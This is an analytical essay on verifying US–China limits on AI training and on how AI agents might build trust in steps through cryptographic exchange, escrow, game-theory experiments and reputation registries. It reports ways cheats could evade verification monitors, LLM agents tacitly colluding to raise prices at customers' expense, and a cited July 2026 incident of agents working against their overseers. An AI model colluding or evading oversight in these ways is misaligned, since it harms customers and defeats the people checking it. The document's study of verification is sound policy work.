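Other countries and AI companies can make limited safety commitments without the United States and China. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies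 that signed could still practise sending each other alerts, and governments could later copy whatever worked.

### Chips, copying and the American lead

The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, it tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting them in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs as a test of the détente. The US trade representative has said that chip controls are not part of the AI talks, according to Wang. Excluding them protects the talks from a dispute that could end them, but it also means the United States can't use the talks to offer the concession China probably wants most.

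Chips would be an awkward concession anyway, because the United States could stop future sales but could not recover chips it had already delivered, much like the fuel oil it sent to North Korea. Chips may also become less useful in bargaining. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they are allowed to buy under licence because China is building its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind.

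On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew, and China called the accusation groundless. He Lifeng still met Bessent for talks 12 days later, but the dispute makes deeper exchanges harder because American officials may worry that anything they share about how a model works will help someone copy it.

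The American lead makes it hard to design a fair limit. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If an agreement halves everyone's speed, Chinese companies will need a year to reach today's American level instead of six months. If the limit applies only to the most advanced models, it will at first slow only the Americans, and the Chinese will catch up in a year. Each government has a reason to prefer the version the other would reject. A smaller lead would make this easier to settle. Wang cites a Stanford report in which people comparing answers from each country's best public model would prefer the American one only about 55 per cent of the time, but public models are weak evidence of what companies keep inside their laboratories.

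Each side can also suspect the other of using talks to gain time. Americans may fear that China will discuss safety while it catches up. Chinese officials have reason to fear that the United States wants a slowdown that preserves its lead, because prominent Americans say they want to stay ahead. Amodei's September essay warned that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) welcomed the dialogue but criticized technology barriers and zero-sum thinking.

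A more demanding step, such as telling the other side before starting a very large training run and letting it check, would test these suspicions better than more meetings, which will not settle them. Trump and Xi will have a chance to discuss such a step in mid-December, when they expect to meet again in Miami. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. However, an AI agreement would probably have to remain in force after both leaders have left office.

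## What could AI rivals verify at each step, and is there time to climb?

A limit on very large training runs would require the United States and China each to check whether the other's declared data centres were doing only what it said, and whether it had secret ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem this way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They conclude that states could eventually solve both parts, but that many of the tools still need to be built or properly tested. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions, such as that a country could spread one training run across many small sites.

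Better checks allow less restrictive agreements. An inspector can easily see that a data centre has shut down, but needs much better tools to tell whether a busy one is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. IFP therefore warns that without progress on these tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. The table lists four checks, starting with the crudest.

| Check | Limit it could support | What each side reveals | How a side could stop |
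|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Switching off some or all of them | Where its data centres are and how big | Expel the inspectors |
| Showing that chips only run finished models | A pause in training | Roughly how busy its chips are | Reconnect cables, remove sensors |
| Re-running samples of declared work | A cap on the size or kind of training | Samples of code and data, on machines that should then erase them | Refuse further samples |
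| Testing models in a shared data centre | Safety standards for each model | Only the agreed results, if the security holds | Stop bringing models |

Either side could end any of these checks within days, which makes them less risky to accept, but it could not take back what it had already revealed. A country that discloses all its data centres gives a military rival a list of targets, so it might prefer to start with large sites that satellites can already see.

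### Counting chips

Under the simplest scheme in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), inspectors would visit each data centre, count its AI chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology and could begin as soon as governments let the inspectors in.

A trusted server could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths must be within 200 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it on a machine elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

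Neither method finds chips that a country has not declared. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards, because the supply chain is narrow and a hidden data centre may be hard to detect. Inspectors would also have to trace the chips that manufacturers have already sold. They might have to visit fairly small sites, since several sites with 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run.

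Employees might expose a site that inspectors had missed. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, and think whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation. If 50 people know the purpose of a secret project, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. A government could reduce this chance by choosing loyal staff or by using AI agents in place of people.

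### Showing that chips only run finished models

AI chips can train a new model or run a finished one (inference). Rivals that agreed to pause training could keep serving customers if each could show that its chips did only inference.

One way to do this is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. Answers to users are short texts that would pass easily through the slow connection, but chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to its billions of numbers. If a model has 100 billion numbers of two bytes each, a full update is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send at one megabyte per second. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the code, and minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough.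 However, engineers are learning to train models with less communication, and the 128 chips could still train a small model among themselves.

Electricity use can also reveal training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil to record the current flowing to an AI chip for 23.4 hours, while the chip was idle, training or doing inference. A program learned the pattern of the permitted work and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the training periods, even when Kimpson disguised them in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the program caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

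The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, inspectors who monitored 10,000 chips separately would get about 27,000 false alarms a day, though they could ignore any that did not affect many chips at once. A more serious problem is that the program learns from a recording, and if the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the program can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were really doing during the recording.

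Anthropic is developing a cryptographic method called FlashProve. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a provider could commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify pacing rules. For example, a company could prove that it was using only an approved model for its AI research. But the proofs would not cover any work the company left out, so inspectors would still have to account for all its chips.

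In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the effort into checks of this kind. Checking the training itself is harder but would let some training continue. An inference-only rule would also leave a large loophole, because thousands of copies of an existing model could do AI research during the pause and have the next model fully designed by the time it ended, without breaking the agreement.

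### Re-running samples of the work

Rivals that want to allow some training could keep records of everything their chips do. Each would choose random samples of the other's records and re-run the recorded computations to see whether the results matched. If a company falsified 1 per cent of its records, 300 samples would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record, however many records there were. If it falsified only 0.1 per cent, inspectors would need about 3,000 samples for the same chance.

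The company could also leave work out of its records, so inspectors would have to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. Suppose a country has a million declared chips and a forbidden training run would take 30 million chip-hours. The chips provide about 730 million chip-hours a month, so inspectors would have to account for 96 per cent of those hours to rule out a run within that month. If the run could be spread over three months, they would have to account for almost 99 per cent.

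Chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors must accept small differences, which a cheat might exploit. Re-running a sample also requires the code, data and model, so it has to happen on machines that neither side can use to steal them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two attempts to use such methods on real equipment. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps intercept the data that chips send each other, and a method called DiFR compares a re-run with the original, allowing for small numerical differences. Amodo is also working on ways to wipe a machine's memory, which could protect the samples after a check.

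Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a test site with H100 servers. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is a good arrangement because a company testing its own product might choose easy tests. But Amodo's article gives no results for either project, so it provides no evidence that the methods would withstand a determined cheat.

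### A data centre that both sides trust

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and oversee together. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes roughly how it would work:

1. A developer does its work on hardware that also produces cryptographic commitments. These act like fingerprints, because they identify the data without revealing it.
2. The developer later brings the data to the shared data centre, which checks it against the fingerprints.
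3. The other side brings its tests, and the computers run them.
4. Both sides see the agreed result, such as a pass or a fail, and nothing else.

The tests may need to stay secret too. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried a small version of this with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They showed how organizations could inspect each other's code and then run it on private data from several organizations. The method depends on hardware that can process data without exposing it, such as recent Nvidia chips with "confidential computing" features. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today. He reports no failures, but gives no figures for cost or for attempts to break the security.

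Harack would not rely on confidential computing to keep out the United States or China if either tried hard to break it. A data centre shared by rival states would need stronger protection, and both states would have to trust its chips, which one of them might have designed. IFP wants American companies and the government to build a pilot and let intelligence agencies try to defeat it. At first, a small cluster that both rivals trusted would be enough to re-run samples.

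### How detection lag limits the size of a step

Better checks shorten the detection lag between a violation and its discovery. AI is advancing so quickly that a lag of a few months could matter a great deal. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If one side freezes its models while the other secretly continues at that rate, the cheat gets ahead by a factor of:

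- gain = 2^(months of cheating / 3.6)

The best public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. In six months, a cheat could increase that length by a factor of about 3.2, to about 86 hours, while its rival stayed at 27. In one month, it would gain a factor of only about 1.2.

Suppose each side could tolerate the other getting ahead by a factor of at most 1.5. The table shows how much each side could safely slow down, depending on how long the other could cheat before facing a response.

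| Time before the victim responds | Cheat's gain over a frozen rival | Largest safe slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | Complete stop |
| 2 months | 1.5 | Complete stop |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 70 per cent |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 35 per cent |
| 12 months | 10 | 18 per cent |

These times include detecting the violation, interpreting the evidence and restarting work. If interpreting and restarting took a month, a complete stop would be safe only if inspectors discovered cheating within about five weeks. Kimpson's sensor would easily meet that deadline for the chips it monitored. But an undeclared data centre might stay hidden for a year, so the time needed to find secret sites may limit the size of a safe step more than the time needed to detect cheating at known ones.

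### What the calculation leaves out

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its human completion times are for people new to a project, who work more slowly than those who know it well. Models do worse when success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. A cheat might therefore gain less from AI in choosing what to research than in writing the code.

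Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's measure implies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The calculation depends only on the rate of growth, so a constant gap would not affect it. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If the doubling time in real work were twice as long, a cheat would gain a factor of 1.8 in six months instead of 3.2.

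The doubling time seems fairly reliable for METR's tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. That would make the six-month gain a factor of about 2.9 to 3.6.

The formula also assumes that the cheat advances at its usual speed. A secret project would probably have fewer chips and advance more slowly, but the cheat could also use its improved models to speed up its research. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a similar speed-up cut the doubling time to 1.8 months, the six-month gain would be tenfold.

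A given factor also doesn't always bring the same advantage. A gain of 3.2 could mean somewhat better products, or it could produce a model able to disable the other side's computer systems. If the cheating side were already close to building such a model, even a gain of 1.2 might be too much.

### Is AI moving too fast for gradual trust?

Four steps of six months each would take two years, during which time horizons would grow about a hundredfold at the current rate. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, the stakes took 83 periods to reach their full size, which would be almost seven years if each period were a month. The hardware would also take time. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one promising device, a tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip, in less than two years, but they would then have to install it. Rivals that finished each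 step before preparing the next would probably be too late.

IFP proposes building verification tools before any agreement exists. A good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is little for the leading AI companies, but people with the right expertise are scarcer. IFP reported in August that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May meeting on the subject, but many of them may mainly work in related fields.

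IFP also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how to use their own small clusters, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. This would expose weaknesses in the verification tools before a real agreement depended on them. Companies have commercial reasons to develop some of these tools anyway, because customers may want proof that they are getting the model they paid for.

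The case for building verification tools early is strong, because doing so removes the longest delay and shortens the detection lag, so rivals could take fewer and larger steps. But building them at home does not show whether a rival would accept a limit. The operators of a Chinese data centre would also have little reason to trust a monitoring device that American engineers had designed and tested alone. Each side could choose devices at random from a batch and take them apart, much as American and Soviet scientists tried each other's methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States and China could start this through their existing dialogue without first agreeing on a limit.

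A crisis might come before the verification tools are ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. The rivals would start with the strictest limits and relax them as their checks improved. This would avoid a long series of smaller steps but require a very large first one.

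Without a crisis, the rivals could begin by switching off and sealing a third of their declared chips. Inspectors could confirm this with counts and cameras, and the loss would be roughly within the safe limit for a six-month lag. The main weakness is that either side could move its remaining chips from serving customers to research and barely slow down.

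## Can AI agents build trust with one another in steps?

Companies and governments may need months to complete and check one step, but two AI agents can exchange thousands of messages in a minute. The agents could therefore divide a deal into far smaller steps than people would have patience for. Cryptographers have studied this approach since the early 1980s and have proved some limits on what it can achieve.

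### Why two agents cannot guarantee a fair swap

Suppose agent A is buying a data file from agent B. A holds a digital signature that authorizes the payment, and B holds the key that unlocks the file. They want a fair exchange, in which either both get what they were promised or neither does. But some message must be the first to give one of them everything it needs. The agent that receives this message can stop without completing its side of the exchange, and adding more messages only changes which message gives it that chance.

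The computer scientists Even and Yacobi pointed out this difficulty in 1980. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) explains that their proof covers any protocol in which a single message takes one side from knowing nothing about the other's signature to having all of it. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* states the limit more broadly, saying that such protocols cannot be fair without a trusted third party. Unlike the unravelling of a fixed series of swaps, which depends on what each side wants, this problem leaves one side able to cheat even when the protocol is perfectly designed.

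Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved a related result. Two agents might want to toss a coin by exchanging messages, for example to decide which of them takes the first risk. If one quits partway, the other must still settle on a result, since otherwise an agent that was losing could cancel the toss. At the start, the results the two agents would fall back on are unrelated, and at the end they always match. Somewhere in between, one agent must learn something about the outcome before the other does, and it can quit if the outcome looks bad. If honest agents always agree on the result after r rounds, a cheat can shift the odds by at least:

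- shift = 1 / (8r + 2)

With ten rounds, a cheat can raise the chance of one result from 50 per cent to at least 51.2 per cent. With 100 rounds, the minimum advantage is about a tenth of a percentage point. More rounds reduce this advantage but never remove it.

### Releasing a secret bit by bit

Two agents can make a swap nearly fair without a referee. Blum (1983), in *How to Exchange (Secret) Keys*, and Even and colleagues independently developed ways to release secrets gradually. Suppose each agent holds a 128-bit key, a string of 128 zeros and ones, that unlocks something the other wants. They take turns revealing one bit at a time. If B quits just after receiving a bit, B is one bit ahead. Each unknown bit doubles the number of possible keys, so B has half as many left to try as A.

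This makes quitting fairly pointless if the two agents' computers are equally fast, but not if B's are much faster. The table shows how long each agent would need to try every remaining key, assuming that A can test a billion keys a second.

| Bits B still lacks when it quits | A's search | B's search, equal computers | B's search, 1,000 times the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37 minutes | 18 minutes | 1 second |
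| 50 | 26 days | 13 days | 19 minutes |
| 60 | 73 years | 37 years | 13 days |

If B has 1,000 times A's computing power, it can quit when it still lacks 60 bits of A's key and find them in two weeks, while A would need decades to find B's key. Even and colleagues explicitly assumed that both sides had about the same computing power. That is a poor assumption for AI agents, since one may run on a laptop and the other in a data centre.

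B could also send false bits. Even and colleagues made this risky by having each agent prepare many pairs of secrets, with any one full pair enough to complete the deal. Before the gradual release begins, each agent receives one secret from every pair, and the sender cannot tell which. To spoil 20 pairs, B would have to falsify at least one secret in each. Each time, there is an even chance that A already holds that secret and catches the lie, so B would go undetected about once in a million attempts. Brickell, Chaum and colleagues, in *Gradual and Verifiable Release of a Secret*, developed a method that lets the receiver check every bit on arrival.

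Unequal computing power is harder to deal with. In *Timed Commitments*, Boneh and Naor replaced the search for a key with a calculation that extra machines cannot speed up much. It squares a number repeatedly, and each squaring needs the previous result. A trillion squarings at a million a second would take about 12 days, whether the agent had one computer or a thousand. If one side quits early, both need similar amounts of time to finish. A faster single chip would still help, and the method depends on nobody finding a shortcut. Boneh and Naor also proved that any protocol that limits a quitter's advantage in this way needs many rounds, which is more practical for agents than for diplomats.

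### A referee who acts only in disputes

A trusted third party makes fair exchange possible, but a referee who handles every deal is expensive and can become overloaded. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, therefore designed a protocol in which the referee does nothing unless someone cheats or a computer crashes. For A's payment and B's airline ticket, it works roughly like this:

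1. Each agent locks its signature so that only the referee can open it, and sends the locked copy to the other.
2. Each agent checks that the locked copy contains the right signature. A mathematical proof lets it do this without seeing the signature itself.
3. The agents exchange the real signatures.
4. If B takes A's signature and disappears, A sends B's locked copy to the referee, who opens it.

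B gains nothing by disappearing, so the referee should rarely be needed. Either agent can ask the referee to end the exchange fairly at any time. Earlier protocols used deadlines, which left an honest agent waiting if they were long and exposed it to cheating if they were short.

The referee could still collude with one side or go offline. It also needs something it can unlock or enforce. For example, it can release a signature, but it cannot make an agent that has been paid for a report write it.

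### Escrow run by a program

Agents can also use automated escrow, in which a program holds the money. The program is usually a smart contract, which runs on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain). *OptiSwap* (Eckey, Faust and Schlosser, 2019) uses a smart contract as a referee for sales of digital goods, and the contract is designed to do very little unless the buyer and seller disagree. Automated escrow does not get round the old impossibility results, because the blockchain is itself a third party that the agents have to trust instead of a bank or a lawyer.

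*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard escrow for jobs between agents on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. The client deposits the payment, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator named at the start either releases the money or refunds it. The client cannot withdraw the money alone before the deadline. But if the evaluator has not decided by then, anyone can trigger a full refund, even if the provider delivered on time. The draft has no appeals process, and the client can act as its own evaluator, so it could look at the work, reject it and take the money back.

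An optional add-on for currency swaps has another weakness. The client sends the provider the money to convert, and the provider must deposit the new currency before submitting the job. If the provider never makes the deposit, the client can recover its fee, but the draft describes no way to recover the money it sent. The client could limit its loss by sending $10 at a time instead of $1,000, or avoid it by requiring the provider to deposit first.

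Deposits from both sides can protect each side from the other. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a proposed identity standard for agents, a developer described one such system, AgentChain. The client puts the payment in escrow, and the worker adds a deposit and returns the result of a computation. Anyone can dispute the result for a limited time. If someone does, the two parties to the dispute narrow their disagreement to a single step, which takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. AgentChain then checks that step and gives the loser's deposit to the winner.

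Suppose a worker can save $10 by inventing an answer instead of computing it, but loses a $50 deposit if caught. If someone checks at least one job in five, cheating will on average lose the worker at least as much as it saves, even before counting the lost payment. Checkers also put down a deposit when they challenge an answer, which discourages false accusations. However, checkers earn money only by catching cheats, so they may stop checking if workers become honest.

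The method also needs a result that is the same each time. Two honest agents asked for a market report will write different ones, and no single step will show which is better. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* describes an escrow that avoids disputes by releasing money only when it receives a mathematical proof. That would help a client check that an agent had run the promised program, but not that the report was good.

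### How language-model agents behave

Cryptography can limit what an agent loses if its partner cheats. To take larger steps, the agent also needs some idea of what its partner will do. Researchers have been testing language models in games designed for people. In an early study by Xie and colleagues, summarized in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models took the roles of 53 invented people who each had $10. Each could send any part of it to a partner, who received three times that amount and could return some. The models generally showed trust. But the study relied partly on the reasons the models wrote down, which, according to *The AI in the Mirror*, do not reliably explain their behaviour.

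*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes another early experiment, in which Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended not to defect first, and their play changed sharply when the opponent defected in more than about 30 per cent of rounds.

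Results from human players may be a poor guide to how AI agents behave. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In some games, the same two players stayed together, and in others, one player knew that its opponent would change between rounds. In both settings, every model cooperated at a different rate from humans.

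The models also differ from each other. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had copies of the same model play six repeated games together. The table shows the average payoff in four of those games.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.62 | 5.00 | 2.44 |
| Public goods | 5.15 | 5.59 | 5.38 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 1.12 | 1.15 | 2.05 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | −0.73 | −1.39 | −0.38 |

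In the weakest-link game, as in Weber's, the lowest choice limits what everyone earns. The Claude players earned exactly 5 every time, while individual GPT-5.2 payoffs fell as low as −6. But Claude did worst in the volunteer's dilemma, where somebody has to take a loss for the group. A good record in one kind of game is therefore weak evidence about another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation also varied between companies and between generations of models, so an agent's old record may mean little after its operator installs a new model.

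Step-by-step trust depends on whether behaviour at small stakes predicts behaviour at large ones. In theory, multiplying every payoff in a game by ten should not change how anyone plays, because the same choice still pays better. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested this with five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20, and found that scale did affect cooperation. Each model played itself for ten rounds at ten different scales, in five languages. In the investment games of *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), models mostly invested nothing, their whole budget or a simple fraction such as half, which is a crude way to control risk.

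The payoff-scaling experiment also gave each agent one line describing it as cooperative or selfish. A real operator could change such a line after an agent had passed a trial, and the agent's partners would still see the same name and clean record.

Agents may also fail to use what they learn. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), several agents negotiated repeatedly, and one of them could be a secret adversary. After each game, the agents rated one another by one of three methods: free judgement, scores for five kinds of behaviour, or a formula called the beta reputation system. In its standard form, the formula is:

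- trust = (good outcomes + 1) / (all outcomes + 2)

Under this formula, an agent scores 0.9 after eight good deals. If the ninth is a fraud, its score falls only to 0.82, whether the fraud cost one dollar or a million. A cheat could therefore build up a good score through small, honest deals and then commit a large fraud, unless the formula gave larger deals more weight.

The agents in the study estimated trust accurately, but without guidance they did not get significantly better results than agents that ignored trust. An operator could turn these estimates into a fixed rule, such as a maximum deal size for each level of trust, instead of leaving the decision to the agent.

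Talking seems to help agents, as it helped people in public-goods games. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) found that play was more stable when agents could send messages without penalty. Its prompts told agents that the game would continue for an unknown number of rounds, which keeps cooperation from unravelling backward from a known last round. Agents hired for one job would not have that advantage.

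### Trust at someone else's expense

The clearest example of agents building trust in steps comes from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026). Two agents acted as competing sellers and chose how much to produce. The price was 15 minus their total output, and they had no production costs.

In the first round, each agent produced 5 units and earned 25. The first agent then cut its output to 4, which lowered its own profit to 24 and raised its rival's to 30. It cut again, to 3.75, before the second agent followed. By the fifth round, both were producing 3.75 and earning about 28 each. This is close to Osgood's method, except that the first agent did not announce its cuts.

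Their customers were worse off, because total output fell from 10 to 7.5 and the price rose from 5 to 7.5. If the managers of two real companies had agreed to do this, they would probably have broken antitrust law. Agents that trust each other can also work against the people overseeing them, as in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents that METR investigated.

### Showing the code

A rival can read a simple program's code and come close to proving what it will do next, but cannot inspect a government's intentions this way. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing a move. The players are in equilibrium if neither could do better by submitting a different program.

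For example, each AI company in the earlier prisoner's dilemma might submit a program that slows down if the other program is identical and races otherwise. Both then slow down and earn 4. If one company instead submitted a program that always races, it would get 2, because the other program would race too. The companies can cooperate in a single exchange, without future dealings or a referee, as long as each runs the program it submitted.

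This program is fragile, because one extra space in the rival's code would make it race. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies more flexible programs, such as DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The paper proves the outcome for every pairing of eight programs and checks the proofs by computer. An AI agent built on Claude models wrote some of the proofs.

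Longer programs are harder to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other, the top finishers ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was unreliable. Language models may be better at analysing code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, they wrote programs that read an opponent's code and adapted to it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* lets agents write their strategies in ordinary prose for a language model to interpret.

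A language-model agent is harder to check than a short program because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers as well as its written instructions, and nobody can yet interpret those numbers well enough to prove what it will do. An operator could also show one set of instructions and run another. Special hardware can certify which software is running, if the other side trusts the chip's maker. An agent that reveals its whole strategy may also give away too much, such as the highest price it would pay.

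### Reputation when names are cheap

An agent can show its past record instead of its code, but its operator can choose which records to show. Suppose someone runs 100 copies of an agent that cheats on one job in ten. After ten jobs each, about 35 copies will have clean records by luck. The operator can delete the other 65 and advertise the 35 as reliable. This is harder for a human cheat, who has only one record.

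In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed three public registries to help agents judge other agents they don't know. One gives each agent an identity, another collects ratings from clients, and the third records independent checks of an agent's work. The proposal recommends more security for riskier jobs, such as medical diagnosis, than for low-risk ones, such as ordering a pizza. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, lets owners transfer an identity, so a cheat could buy one with a good record. It also notes that fake clients can inflate an agent's ratings.

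The registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026, and the ratings are already unreliable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found widespread manipulation through fake identities on all three blockchains it studied. A single rating, which cost between $0.0027 and $0.055 to post, was enough to fake a reputation. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can get around this by using a new account. According to *AgentValve* (2026), more than 98 per cent of ratings include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Independent checks would be better evidence, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found in April that hardly anyone was using the registry for them.

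Requiring proof of payment would help less than it seems, because a cheat could pay itself and lose only the transaction fee.

A better defence is to make every new name start small. Suppose established agents earn $2 a job, and newcomers earn $1 for their first 50 jobs. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name then loses $50 in earnings, so a fraud that gains it less than $50 leaves it worse off. However, every honest newcomer also loses the $50, and the amount an established agent could gain by cheating still has to be limited.

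*AgentValve* proposes a limit on how much a cheat can take by using fake accounts. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to the agents it knows, and authority to take payments can pass only along these connections. If honest agents have extended $50 in total to a cheat's group of accounts, the cheat can take at most $50, even after creating a thousand more accounts. This is more useful than an average rating because it limits the loss even when nobody has identified the fakes.

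### Paying in very small steps

Other standards deal with whether an agent has permission to spend its owner's money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed digital records called mandates, which Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes as recording what a user has authorized an agent to do. The alliance is an industry body that sets authentication standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the alliance announced on 28 April that Google had given it AP2, and that two technical groups would develop common rules. Members from OpenAI, Google and CVS Health chair the authentication group, according to the FIDO Alliance. A mandate could help settle an argument over whether a user approved a purchase, but it does not ensure that the seller delivers.

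Another protocol, x402, lets an agent pay for a web page, a piece of data or a computation as it requests it. The server sends a price, the agent signs a payment, and the server returns the item after the payment goes through, so the buyer always pays first. IETF's *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), a draft proposal, notes that the basic protocol defines these three messages but doesn't define standard stages for a payment before and after them. Two agents could therefore disagree about whether a delayed payment had failed.

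The buyers accept this risk partly because each payment is tiny. OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026) reports 75.41 million transactions worth $24.24 million over 30 days, an average of about 32 cents each. A seller that keeps the money and delivers nothing gains 32 cents and probably loses a customer. Such small payments work well for goods that come in small, useful pieces. To pay for a $50,000 job this way, an agent would have to divide it into about 155,000 parts, most of which would be worthless until the job was finished.
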